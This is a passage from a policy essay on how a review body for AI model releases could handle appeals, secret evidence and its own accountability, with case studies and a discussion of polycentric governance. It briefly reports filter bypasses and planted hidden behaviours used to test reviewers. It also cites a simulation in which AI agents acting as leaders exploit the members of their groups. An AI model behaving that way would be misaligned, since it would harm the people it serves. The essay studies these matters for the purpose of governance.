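| Panel sends the case back | Another hearing, perhaps with the ban still in force | Testers may repeat their mistake, at further cost to users |

### Whether the order applies during the appeal

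A developer could win its appeal and still lose most of its model's value if the order stayed in force throughout. In the earlier example of an emergency suspension, three days offline cost $20 million. At that rate, a 45-day appeal would cost $300 million. But pausing the order for those 45 days would leave a dangerous model in public use and give every developer a reason to appeal, even with a weak case.

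At FINRA, an internal appeal suspends most penalties, although a hearing officer can impose conditions to protect customers in the meantime. Orders to stop harmful conduct apply at once, and asking the SEC for review does not suspend them unless the SEC agrees, under FINRA's *9870. Application to SEC for Review*. An AI body could likewise enforce a recall for an ongoing danger immediately, even during an appeal. A fine, or a ban on future releases for past misconduct, could wait until the appeal is decided.

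Private bodies also face a constitutional limit on the government power they can be given. Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) recounts how FINRA, a private regulator, moved to expel the brokerage firm Alpine Securities over alleged violations that included improper fees. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that expelling the firm before SEC review probably violated the constitutional limit.

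Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the ruling covered only expedited expulsions, and that FINRA could redesign them so that government review came first. On 2 June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge, leaving FINRA's structure intact but open to later lawsuits, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

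FINRA changed its rules the same day. Under FINRA's *9370. Application to SEC for Review*, an expulsion upheld on internal appeal now doesn't take effect until the SEC has finished its review, if the firm asks for one in time. FINRA (2025) also proposed a short delay before various other measures take effect, so that a firm has time to ask for them to be suspended.

An industry-funded AI body that could exclude a company from the American market would probably have to do the same. A court might treat an order to withdraw a developer's only model much like an expulsion. The body could still act quickly if a government official reviewed its evidence and signed the emergency order. A federal agency would avoid this problem, though it would still owe the developer due process.

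EU agencies also differ on whether an appeal suspends a decision. An appeal to the chemicals agency's board does, while one to the aviation agency's board generally does not. The difference may make sense because an unsafe aircraft can kill people within hours, while many of the chemicals agency's decisions require companies to supply more data. A review body could likewise automatically suspend a demand for more paperwork during an appeal but leave an emergency recall in force.

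If the body refuses a hosted model before launch, the panel could allow a limited release during the appeal, perhaps to 10,000 users whom the developer can monitor. A refusal of downloadable weights has to stand until the appeal ends, because nobody could recall the weights once they were released.

Courts deciding whether to suspend an order compare the harm on each side. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the designations against Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that the court described the harm to the company as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's need to control its AI supply during a war. The California court had blocked the other designation in March. A recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users would harm many people besides its developer, so a panel should consider their losses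 before leaving the order in force.

### Who may appeal

The developer needs standing, the right to bring a challenge, because the order is addressed to it. But its interests may differ from its customers'. A developer with a newer model to sell might accept a recall that forces a hospital to rebuild its software. It might also leave an order unchallenged to preserve its relationship with the government.

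The SEC's rules are broader. *Appeal of determinations by self-regulatory organizations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets "any person who is aggrieved" ask the SEC to review certain decisions, including limits on access to services that FINRA or one of its members offers. A customer cut off from an AI model is in a comparable position. Meta already lets individual users appeal decisions about posts to its Oversight Board.

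Millions of separate appeals over one recall would be unmanageable, so the panel could hear a few representative customers together, giving priority to those that run critical services, and let the others submit written evidence. Customers should be able to ask for a longer changeover or an exception for defensive work even if the developer accepts the recall.

People endangered by an approval have the hardest time challenging it. A federal court will hear them only if they can show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the approval caused and the court could remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a group of doctors could not challenge FDA decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get, because the decisions had not injured them. A water company whose control system a model can break into might be able to show such an injury, but a person who fears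 an engineered pandemic probably could not, even if the fear is well founded.

Congress cannot waive that requirement for federal courts, but it could let a wider group appeal to a panel inside the agency. The main argument for doing so is that appeals would otherwise push the body toward approval. Developers would use good lawyers to challenge refusals, while nobody would challenge approvals. After losing a few cases, officials might approve doubtful models to avoid another case. Public challenges would also give outside researchers a way to present a jailbreak that the testers missed.

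The arguments against public challenges are also serious. A company could use one to delay a competitor, perhaps through a group it quietly funds. Opponents of AI in general could challenge every model. Hearings might also spread details of the attack they were meant to prevent. With a hosted model, anyone who finds a danger can instead report it and ask for a suspension, which may be quicker than reopening the approval.

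A sensible compromise would be to admit only challenges that offer specific evidence that the body overlooked or misread something important. Challengers would have to disclose who paid for the work. A hosted model would stay available unless the panel found an immediate danger. For downloadable weights, the body could announce its approval ten days before publication to leave time for challenges.

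Few members of the public could afford to analyse a frontier model. The law could create a public advocate with a small technical staff, access to the confidential file and the right to appeal approvals to the panel. The advocate would see evidence that outsiders cannot and could drop weak complaints. But the office would help only if its budget and leadership did not depend on the officials whose approvals it challenged.

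### Secret evidence

A body that reviews hacking tools and biological risks will sometimes have evidence it cannot publish. Before withholding evidence, it should have to show that disclosure would do harm. In the California case, the government defended the lack of notice partly by citing a statute that allows it to limit disclosure, although it had filed its entire record publicly.

Unclassified summaries are the least disruptive solution. A useful summary would tell the developer that testers got a specific version of its model to write a working attack on industrial equipment in six of 20 attempts, and when the tests took place. The developer could then search its logs and check whether its filters were on. A statement that the model "poses cyber risks" would be too vague to answer. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that people under anti-terrorism control orders must be told enough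 of the case against them to instruct their lawyers effectively, and an AI review body could adopt the same test.

**Cleared counsel** can read the evidence itself, as can a developer's own engineers if they have security clearance. The engineers' access is useful in AI cases because the developer's staff may be the only people who can explain an odd result. However, the lawyer may not be able to tell the client what the evidence contains, and the government decides who gets clearance. Anthropic obtained its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California. A start-up or university facing a 72-hour deadline would need access to people the government had already cleared.

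**Special advocates** are security-cleared lawyers who represent someone who is not allowed to see the evidence. Britain and Canada use them in some national security cases. Once they have read the secret material, they generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent, so they may not learn that an alarming fact has an innocent explanation. A lawyer working alone might also miss a flaw in a model test, so the review body would need to pair each advocate with a cleared technical expert from outside the team that ran the tests.

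**Closed hearings** let a judge see all the evidence without the developer present. *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing* (Chu, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the appeals court found the lower court was wrong to rely only on the unclassified record. DJI stayed on the Pentagon's list while the judge examined the classified evidence for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. A judge who sees the evidence can at least check whether it exists and supports the order. But without an advocate for the developer in the room, the judge hears only the government's explanation of it.

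These methods work better together, with a summary for the developer and a cleared advocate and expert at the closed hearing. Sometimes the government will refuse to release even a summary, perhaps because it would expose a spy. With a judge's approval, an emergency stop could still rest on the undisclosed evidence for a few days, but a lasting recall should not, because the developer would have no way to correct a mistake or show that it had fixed the problem. Under this rule, the government may occasionally have to restore a model it has good reason to fear, or reveal a secret to keep the model offline.

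## How the review body answers for its own decisions

An appeal can correct one bad decision, but it will not show that a review body has become lax, slow or timid over hundreds of decisions. Someone also has to judge the body's whole record and have the power to act on that judgment.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), calls the person or institution that holds a decision-maker to account a forum. The forum must be able to hear explanations, ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker must face possible consequences.

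Publishing reasons makes the review body only partly accountable. Suppose it approves a model and posts 40 pages of reasons, and a month later criminals use the model to shut down a port. The public can read the reasons but can't make the members explain why they discounted a warning, and nothing has to change if their explanation is poor. Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability, because a forum needs information, but not as a replacement for the forum.

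A forum could make the review body reopen a case, replace a faulty test or give up a power it had misused. The consequences need not include dismissal. Fixed terms would no longer protect members if legislators could dismiss them over an unpopular decision.

### Four forums

The legislature has the most power over the body, since it can summon the chair, rewrite the mandate and cut the budget. It also has the least time and technical knowledge, and some members will want to help a developer in their district.

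An inspector general or independent auditor can read confidential files, interview staff and choose which cases to examine, but usually can't enforce its recommendations. Bovens points out that consequences can come from elsewhere, as when parliament puts pressure on a minister after a critical audit. The law could require the review body to answer each recommendation within 60 days, and require a legislative committee to hold a hearing on any that the body rejects.

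Courts decide whether the review body stayed within the law. Journalists, researchers, customers and other members of the public can find mistakes that officials missed, but they see only the published record and can do little more than embarrass the body.

These forums will want different things, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A legislator may complain that a review took six weeks while the inspector general complains that the testers rushed. The body may then try to please whichever forum can hurt it most, usually the one that sets its budget. Fixing and publishing its criteria in advance would give it some defence against these conflicting demands.

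### What goes into a decision record

Forums face the problem of many hands, in which a decision passes through so many committees and officials that outsiders can't tell who was responsible for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision to have a named owner, senior enough to make the naming meaningful. On a body that votes, the presiding member could sign the decision and answer questions about it, while the record listed everyone's vote. The owner would not take the blame for a failure of the whole institution.

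The owner should sign before the decision takes effect, because people who already know the outcome can write reasons to fit it. Members who disagree should publish their dissents, as appeal judges do. A dissent may give the losing side grounds for appeal, but an auditor can also use it to see where the majority was most likely to be wrong.

A separate log would record, with a name and a reason, each time a member overrode staff advice, an official granted more time or a developer restricted access. Thirty exceptions in a year involving the same developer would need explaining, even if each looked reasonable on its own.

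The public version of a record might look like this. Every detail is invented.

| Entry | Public text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Model X may launch as a hosted service from 14 March 2028, with conditions. Five votes to two. |
| Owner | Maria Lind, presiding member. Signed 13 March, 16:10. |
| Standard | With filters on, the model may write a working attack on payment software in at most 2 of 200 attempts. |
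| Results | 9 of 200 at first, then 1 of 200 after the developer changed its filter. |
| Staff advice | Wait three weeks for a retest with new prompts. |
| Override | The majority rejected this advice because the developer can switch the function off within an hour. |
| Conditions | Keep the new filter on and report any bypass within 24 hours. |
| Dissent | The retest reused prompts that the developer had seen, so the new filter may block little else. |
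| Extension | Four days, granted by the chair of the appeal panel after a testing server failed. |
| Forecast | Chance that an outsider bypasses the filter within 90 days: majority 20%, dissenters 60%. |
| Withheld | The attack prompts, until 14 September 2028, so that software makers can fix the flaws. |
| Next review | 12 June 2028, or sooner after a bypass. |

The inspector general would get the full file, including the test transcripts and the names of staff who objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify a record's contents but never its existence, since outsiders could not otherwise count the secret decisions.

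### Decisions not to act

A developer has good reason to complain when the body refuses its model, but often nobody outside the body knows when it dismisses a warning about a model already in use. American courts offer little help, because since 1985 they have generally declined to review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that a supervisor's decisions not to act also be recorded and reviewed. The body could keep a register of serious warnings, showing who closed each one, why, and when it will be reviewed again. The inspector general would re-examine every warning later linked to an incident, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, a bad decision that happened to cause no harm would never come to light.

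Suppose the body closes 400 warnings in a year, and the inspector general re-examines 40 and finds that staff should have pursued four. The best estimate is that staff wrongly closed about 40 of the 400, or 10%. But with such a small sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 24%, so a slightly better result the next year would be little evidence that staff had improved.

An expiry date for the body's mandate, like the nine-year limit in ARI's blueprint, would also make legislators review its overall performance. The small body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would dissolve after two years if no developer or fund had taken part. Letting a body that controls releases expire is riskier, because a deadlocked legislature could end the protection without voting to do so. The inspector general could publish a full evaluation a year before the expiry date, and the law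 could allow a single 12-month extension if legislators had not voted in time.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose publishing two clocks for each new generation of models. The first measures the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second measures how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review.

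Suppose one model takes 200 days to build and 40 to check, and its successor takes 90 to build and 45 to check. Checking time has grown from a fifth of building time to half. The legislature might conclude that the reviewers need more staff, or that developers are moving too fast for anyone to keep up.

The ratio does not measure safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. A ratio of one has no special significance. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about what they call review debt, the unresolved findings from one model that developers carry into the next. They want each developer to announce in advance which evaluations and incident reviews it must finish before taking the next major step.

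Both clocks are easy to manipulate. A developer could label the first month of training an experiment, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the supervisor keep the time. But a review body under pressure to look efficient could declare a review complete too early. The inspector general should therefore check a sample of the raw logs.

### Measures of performance

Yearly statistics can make a review body worse if they reward the wrong thing. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to treat very sick patients. A body judged only by incidents among the models it approved could similarly keep its incident count down by refusing every difficult case.

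| Yearly figure | What it mainly rewards | How the body could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a decision | Speed | Run fewer tests |
| Serious incidents with approved models | Caution | Refuse anything doubtful |
| Number of stops | Whatever the forum prefers | Issue trivial stops, or avoid necessary ones |
| Decisions lost on appeal | Leniency, if mostly developers appeal | Approve models whose developers might sue |
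| Decisions changed after a challenge | Openness to correction | Write weak drafts and then improve them |
| Accuracy of forecasts | Good judgement | Choose easy questions |
| Agreement with a second team's tests | Careful testing | Use a team with the same habits |

Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the number of decisions changed after a challenge as the most informative count. This number shows that objections can matter, but a body that got most decisions right the first time would score badly on it.

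Forecasts are probably a better test of judgement. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If someone bypasses Model X's filter within 90 days, the majority scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the dissenters score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If nobody does, the majority scores 0.04 and the dissenters score 0.36.

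One result could be luck, but after 50 forecasts an auditor could see whether the majority was habitually too confident. This works only for fairly common events, because catastrophes are too rare to provide a useful record. Nor can an auditor score forecasts about what a model would have done if the body stopped its release, because nobody learns the outcome.

### Credit Suisse and the unused power

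In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, so fast that it came close to insolvency, and the authorities arranged for UBS to take it over. The bank's supervisor, FINMA (2023), reported that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank from 2018 to 2022 and identified 382 points requiring action, 113 of them with high or critical risk. It concluded that it had exhausted its options and legal powers.

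The Swiss parliament's inquiry disagreed, finding after 79 hearings that FINMA's supervision of Credit Suisse was intensive but had too little effect (Parliamentary Investigation Committee, 2024). It regretted that FINMA never withdrew its recognition of the bank's guarantees of proper business conduct, which are required for a Swiss banking licence. It also could not understand why FINMA eased the bank's capital requirements in 2017. Without that relief, Credit Suisse would have fallen slightly short of the requirements in 2021 and well short in 2022.

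FINMA (2024) said it understood the criticism of the capital relief and welcomed the call for new powers. The Swiss Federal Council's reply, *Government handling of the CS crisis* (2024), noted that FINMA already had a broad set of instruments. It also defended FINMA's need for discretion in individual cases.

A yearly count of inspections would have made FINMA look excellent. A review of inaction would have examined why FINMA had not used its strongest measure despite repeated scandals, and a log of exceptions would have kept attention on the 2017 relief. But nobody knows whether stronger action would have saved Credit Suisse. The inquiry blamed the bank's managers and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. Credit Suisse declined over several years, while developers may replace a frontier model within months, so an AI body would have to review its inaction much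 more often.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a faulty reading from one sensor and pushed the nose down. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to check much of the aircraft's compliance on its behalf.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which MCAS activated unexpectedly. The Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39%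 of respondents reported undue pressure.

The FAA's behaviour between the crashes matters just as much for a review body. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a software fix there could be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix expected by July 2019, but the second crash happened in March.

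The decision was less reckless than it looks from the figure of 15. That estimate was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service by March, so the predicted risk over a few months was presumably much lower. But the estimate also relied on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly, which Boeing's simulator test gave good reason to doubt. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the analysis. A signed record would have named the person who accepted the risk and stated the assumption about pilots.

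The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the process did not ensure that the authorised employees were independent enough. An AI review body that relied on developers' own tests could make the same mistake while following every rule. It might also take longer to discover the mistake, because crash investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, while harm from a model may be hard to trace to its source.

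### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The auditor Arthur Andersen approved accounts that concealed the true finances of Enron, the energy company that was paying it. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the next year an investigation commissioned by its board found that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities.

The consequences for Andersen came late and all at once. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A forum whose only real penalty is to destroy the reviewer will probably hesitate until the damage is done, so the forums need smaller penalties they can use early.

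Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating a public board that inspects audit firms, partly by reviewing selected audits. An AI review body could face similar inspections. Public or pooled funding would remove Andersen's motive for leniency, but it would not improve a weak test. Inspectors of AI tests would also lack standards as detailed as the accounting standards that the board's inspectors can use.

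### When nobody else can check the tests

Courts have long supervised agencies that know more than judges do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that judges make up for their lack of expertise by examining how an agency reached its decision. They ask whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, rather than plausible ones invented later. A judge could therefore catch an AI review body that ignored evidence, but would probably not notice that its test was too easy, just as a check of the FAA's procedures would have missed the danger in MCAS.

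Other experts may struggle too. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that there is no settled standard for judging whether a general-purpose model's open-ended answers are correct. They cite a 2025 study in which code that passed automatic checks was often still unfit for use. The problem is smaller for some of a review body's questions. Anyone with the same software can check whether an attack works on a test server, but experts may disagree for months about whether an answer would help a novice make a pathogen.

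The body can make its work easier to check by keeping the tested version of the model, the prompts and the complete logs. A second team could then repeat a random sample of tests without knowing the first results. If the teams often disagreed, the inspector general would know that at least one method was unreliable. Agreement would be weaker evidence of reliability if both teams had trained at the same laboratory.

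The inspector general could also ask outside researchers to hide a dangerous behaviour in ten models and mix them with harmless ones. If the body found only six, the public would have some idea of how far to trust a pass. But researchers can plant only dangers they have thought of, so finding all ten would not show that the body could find a new kind of danger. If nobody outside the body can repeat a test, the body should note this in the decision record, and its members should rely less on the result.

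## Polycentric governance and its application to AI

An inspector general or a second testing team can correct a review body only if that body doesn't control them. Polycentric governance extends this idea to a whole system, in which several formally independent decision centres share the work of governing and take account of one another under some common rules. The theory began as a defence of the fragmented way Americans govern their cities.

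### Many governments in one city

In the mid-twentieth century, reformers wanted to merge the many cities, counties and special districts of each American metropolitan area into one large government. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren called this ideal "Gargantua" in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961) and doubted that it would work better. They wrote that a metropolitan area had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other", but that these might still function as a system. Researchers would have to study how the centres behaved before calling them chaotic.

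They argued that a public body should be large enough to control the problem it deals with. Pasadena had severe smog but could do little about it alone, because the polluted air covered much of southern California. County pollution districts were also too small, so the state took a growing role. But a government serving three million people may be the wrong body to plan a local playground.

A small city can benefit from large-scale production by buying services from others. After 1954, newly incorporated cities near Los Angeles contracted with the county for much of what they needed. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with support services included. A city could buy these units, run its own police or look for another supplier.

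Water supply required more cooperation. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct and required neighbouring areas to merge with the city to get the water. This caused so much opposition that later projects needed the neighbours' consent. The cities negotiated through an association and formed a joint water district, which built an aqueduct from the Colorado River. Courts settled disputes over who could pump from shared groundwater.

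If the cities had ignored one another and had no court to go to, the region would have been fragmented rather than polycentric. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) gives three conditions for a polycentric system to perform efficiently. Each unit's size must match the reach of the problem it handles, units must be able to cooperate when that helps them all, and the system must have a way to settle conflicts between them. He admits that the 1961 article seriously neglected the need for general rules that bind every unit. Even a market, with its independent buyers and sellers, depends on someone enforcing property rights and contracts.

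In a polycentric system, no single office has the final say over everything. The US government's reviews of AI models in 2026 were not polycentric because, although several agencies took part, their officials all answered to the same president.

### The police studies

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, who later shared a Nobel prize in economics for her work on governing common resources, tested reformers' claim that larger police departments would give better service. She and her colleagues compared large and small departments serving similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker's paper on Chicago, compared the service that Black residents got from one big-city department and two neighbourhood-sized ones.

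In these cities, the researchers found no large centralised department that outperformed the smaller ones across the measures used. They also studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so duplication was much less common than the reformers had assumed.

The areas with the most efficient policing had many departments doing direct work such as patrols, but only a few suppliers of radio communications and crime lab services. This may be the most useful detail for AI. Several review bodies could make separate decisions about models while sharing secure computers and testing software, which are expensive and don't need to differ between them.

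The police studies are good evidence against the assumption that larger departments are always better. They are weaker evidence that small size causes good service, because communities that kept their own police may have differed from big-city neighbourhoods in other ways. Residents could also judge much of the service directly, for example by how quickly officers came when called. The public cannot judge an AI review body this way, because it cannot observe how many catastrophes the body has prevented.

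### Benefits, costs and when to expect them

Supporters of polycentric governance expect it to use local knowledge, encourage experiments, provide a backup and resist capture. Critics expect duplication, gaps, blurred responsibility and forum shopping, in which a company picks the authority most likely to agree with it. Each of these effects depends on how the centres are arranged.

| Effect | Most likely when | Example from AI review |
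|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Problems vary by place or sector | A health regulator notices that a model confuses two local drug names. |
| Experiment | Centres publish comparable results and can undo mistakes | Two evaluators try different methods on the same hosted model. |
| Backup | Centres use different methods and can get someone to act | A second institute finds a flaw that the first one's tests cannot detect. |
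| Resistance to capture | Different people appoint and pay each centre | A developer wins over one body, but another can still object. |
| Duplication | Centres distrust or cannot see one another's work | Three bodies each demand the same month-long test. |
| Forum shopping | One approval is enough and the developer chooses who gives it | A developer applies only to the most lenient body. |
| Gaps | Nobody has to take cases that fall between mandates | Every body assumes that another is checking internal use. |
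| Blurred responsibility | Several centres shape a decision and none signs it | After an accident, each body says that it only gave advice. |

Having several reviewers could make capture easier or harder, depending on how many must approve a release. A developer that needs just one approval has to win over only the weakest reviewer, and a small reviewer may depend on that developer for much of its income. If the developer needs every reviewer's approval, capture becomes much harder, but a single hostile or understaffed body can block a safe model.

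Competition between centres needs supervision too. In Los Angeles County, a grand jury examined the accounts to stop officials from subsidising contract services with money meant for welfare. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought competition suitable only when the effects of a service stayed mostly within the area that chose it and buyers could measure what they were getting.

Woodrow Wilson argued in 1885 that the more authority is divided, the more irresponsible it becomes. Vincent Ostrom reaches the opposite conclusion, drawing on Thomas Hobbes's view that a ruler with ultimate authority could not be subject to the law. If one body holds all the power, everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody may be able to hold it to account. Sharing power among several bodies can blur responsibility, but a written record of who decided what would meet much of Wilson's objection.

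### How large a centre can safely grow

Large centres cost less per member because more members share the fixed costs. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) uses a simple model to show why large centres may also treat their members worse. In the model, the members of each centre share its running costs equally and let a leader make the decisions. The leader can cheat a member for private gain, but the member may then leave.

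Suppose the group costs 100 a round to run. If one of three members leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises from 33 to 50. If one of 30 leaves, it rises only from 3.33 to 3.45, so the leader has little reason to keep any one member happy.

More generally, if a group has *m* members and a fixed cost of *κ*, losing one member raises each remaining share by *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)). Let *d* be the leader's gain from cheating one member for one round, *α* the probability that this member notices and leaves, and *δ* the probability after each round that the game continues. The leader can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) further rounds, so cheating doesn't pay if

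*α* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*

With the invented values *κ* = 100, *d* = 10, *α* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9, the leader of a group of seven would gain 10 by cheating but face an expected loss of 10.7, and so does not cheat. In a group of eight, the expected loss is only 8.0, so the leader is better off cheating.

A group can also be too small to be worth joining. If members value the control they give up at 70 a round, a group of three isn't worth it, because sharing costs saves each member only 67. A group of four saves each member 75. Thirty people could therefore divide into five, six or seven groups that are both worth joining and honestly led. One group of 30 would be cheaper for everyone, but members' threat to leave would not restrain its leader.

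The researchers also ran ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents. Several centres repeatedly formed, but they didn't last. Groups grew, and their leaders exploited members, who left and formed new groups. In identical situations, agents running on GPT-6 Sol, the larger of two OpenAI models, were about as willing to lead as those running on the smaller GPT-6 Luna, but they started exploiting their members more often.

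AI agents may be a poor guide to how governments and companies behave. The size limit also assumes that leaving is the only penalty, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, reputation or legal sanctions could keep larger centres honest. A developer might also leave an AI review body because it was strict, not only because it was abusive, and members of the public cannot leave at all. Voluntary membership could therefore make reviewers more considerate to developers but less useful to everyone else.

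### Applications to AI

Academic work on polycentric AI governance is mostly conceptual so far. Kleiner (2026), in *Governance of AI and by AI*, describes an outer feedback loop, in which society oversees AI, linked to an inner loop, in which organisations use AI to make decisions. A regulator that used an AI system to choose which developers to inspect would be in both loops, and an error in that system could hide the evidence needed to detect that error.

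Kleiner's framework has three design principles: distributed authority, "reflexive checkpoints" and requisite variety. Reflexive checkpoints are presumably set occasions for reviewing the controls themselves. Requisite variety, which comes from the theory of control systems, means that a controller needs a range of responses at least as wide as the range of problems it faces. A review body that could only approve or ban a model would fall short, since many problems call for something in between. Kleiner predicts that democracies will be resilient but fragmented and autocracies coherent but brittle, and leaves these predictions for others to test.

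*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Elinor Ostrom's design principles to companies that employ AI agents. Ostrom drew the principles from communities that had managed shared resources such as forests and irrigation systems. One principle is graduated sanctions, which start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules. Harré combines the principles with an equation from evolutionary biology that splits a change in average performance into the effects of competition within groups and between groups. For example, an agent that hoards information might outperform its colleagues while making the whole firm less competitive. Good rules change the incentives so that cooperating becomes the better strategy.

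The same conflict could arise among AI reviewers. A lenient reviewer might attract more clients while damaging trust in all the others. With graduated sanctions, a supervisor could respond to the first weak report with a warning and extra checks, and expel a reviewer only for repeated failures. But Harré's theory is mainly about what happens inside firms, so it offers only indirect support for any way of reviewing releases.

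Rosenbacke and colleagues are more specific about who could do what. They see no single centre of control over frontier AI, and describe separate levers that different groups could use without waiting for the others:

- Laboratories can publish who has the power to stop a release and who can overrule that person.
- Governments can attach conditions to contracts and budgets, including those for secret military programmes.
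- Investors can question developers, vote their shares or withhold money.
- Hospitals, banks and other buyers can refuse a supplier that gives poor answers, and can appoint someone to overrule the model in their own work.

These levers could reinforce one another. If a few large hospitals refused to buy from a laboratory that couldn't say who had checked its model, investors would have a financial reason to ask the same question. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that if buyers don't care, the first laboratory to improve its governance pays for it and gets nothing in return. Investors may not press hard either, because many of them have put money into rapid progress. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a law will eventually be needed to bind unwilling laboratories.

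Authority can also be divided by type of decision. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts strong control over dangerous capabilities before a model reaches its users, but would give the organisation using the model the final say over each important action. A bank, for example, knows its customers and legal duties better than the developer, and must answer for a bad loan. This fits the principle of matching authority to the reach of the problem, since the bank could hardly judge whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. Wang has an interest in this conclusion because the paper recommends a control system based on Wang's own earlier work.

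The Just Security proposal, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, would add a layer of accountability independent of both companies and governments. Oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users would take part, giving a voice to people whom the other centres can easily ignore, such as users in small countries. The proposal also includes oversight bodies with binding powers, but has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Without one, a developer could face contradictory orders or follow whichever it preferred.

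### One international body or many

A related debate is whether the world needs one main institution for AI or several. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) draws on a 2020 analysis by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp. A central institution could have more political influence, save money and coordinate its members more easily. Participation might also be simpler, because a small country could send its few experts to one set of meetings. Separate institutions could respond better to particular needs, and the failure or capture of one would do less damage.

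It is harder to predict whether central or polycentric governance would reform faster. A small institution can change its own rules quickly, but a central one can make a reform apply everywhere if it has the capacity and its members agree. If a central body adopts a bad test, however, that mistake also applies everywhere.

Schiff contrasts the EU, where a central AI Office helps apply one law across the member states, with the American preference for separate rules in each sector. But countries don't have to make the same choice for every task. They could share one system for reporting dangerous incidents, for example, and let their own regulators decide how hospitals and schools may use a model. The case for a central authority is strongest when one country's mistake can harm all the others.

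Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren warned that taking conflicts to a higher authority tends to centralise control, and that the higher authority may bring unrelated interests into a local dispute. Governments could likewise use an international AI body to trade safety decisions for concessions on tariffs or chips. Giving the body only narrow powers would reduce this danger.

### Do the lessons transfer to model releases?

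The Ostroms' cases mostly involved recurring local problems, and people could usually correct their mistakes. A city unhappy with its patrols could change suppliers the next year. But if one country lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, people everywhere can download them within hours, and no country can recall them. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that older mechanisms fail in such cases. Bank supervision, for example, depends on national borders, and a product recall depends on getting the product back.

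Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren anticipated part of this objection in their 1961 article. A town has little reason to pay the full cost of reducing pollution that drifts across a whole region, and it can excuse its inaction by pointing to its neighbours. AI developers make much the same excuse about their competitors. For such problems, the three wanted an arrangement wide enough to cover everyone affected, with sanctions if necessary. Their theory therefore supports a broad authority over the most dangerous releases, and it would be a misuse of the theory to let each country set its own standard for those releases.

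A broad authority can coexist with local ones. Towns around Los Angeles kept their own governments after joining the water district. Countries could similarly agree on a minimum standard for releasing model weights and leave other decisions about AI to national bodies. Getting them to agree is the hard part, because the water district offered its members something they badly wanted, while a limit on releases would require countries to give something up.

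Another reply is that much of the release process is repeated and reversible. A handful of companies release new models every few months, usually as hosted services that can be withdrawn, so reviewers have frequent chances to compare findings and improve. They can also try out methods without putting the public at risk. For example, several bodies could test an older model with known weaknesses and see whose tests find the most. But an older model may teach reviewers little about a new kind of danger, and an accident during training can happen before any reviewer has seen the new model.

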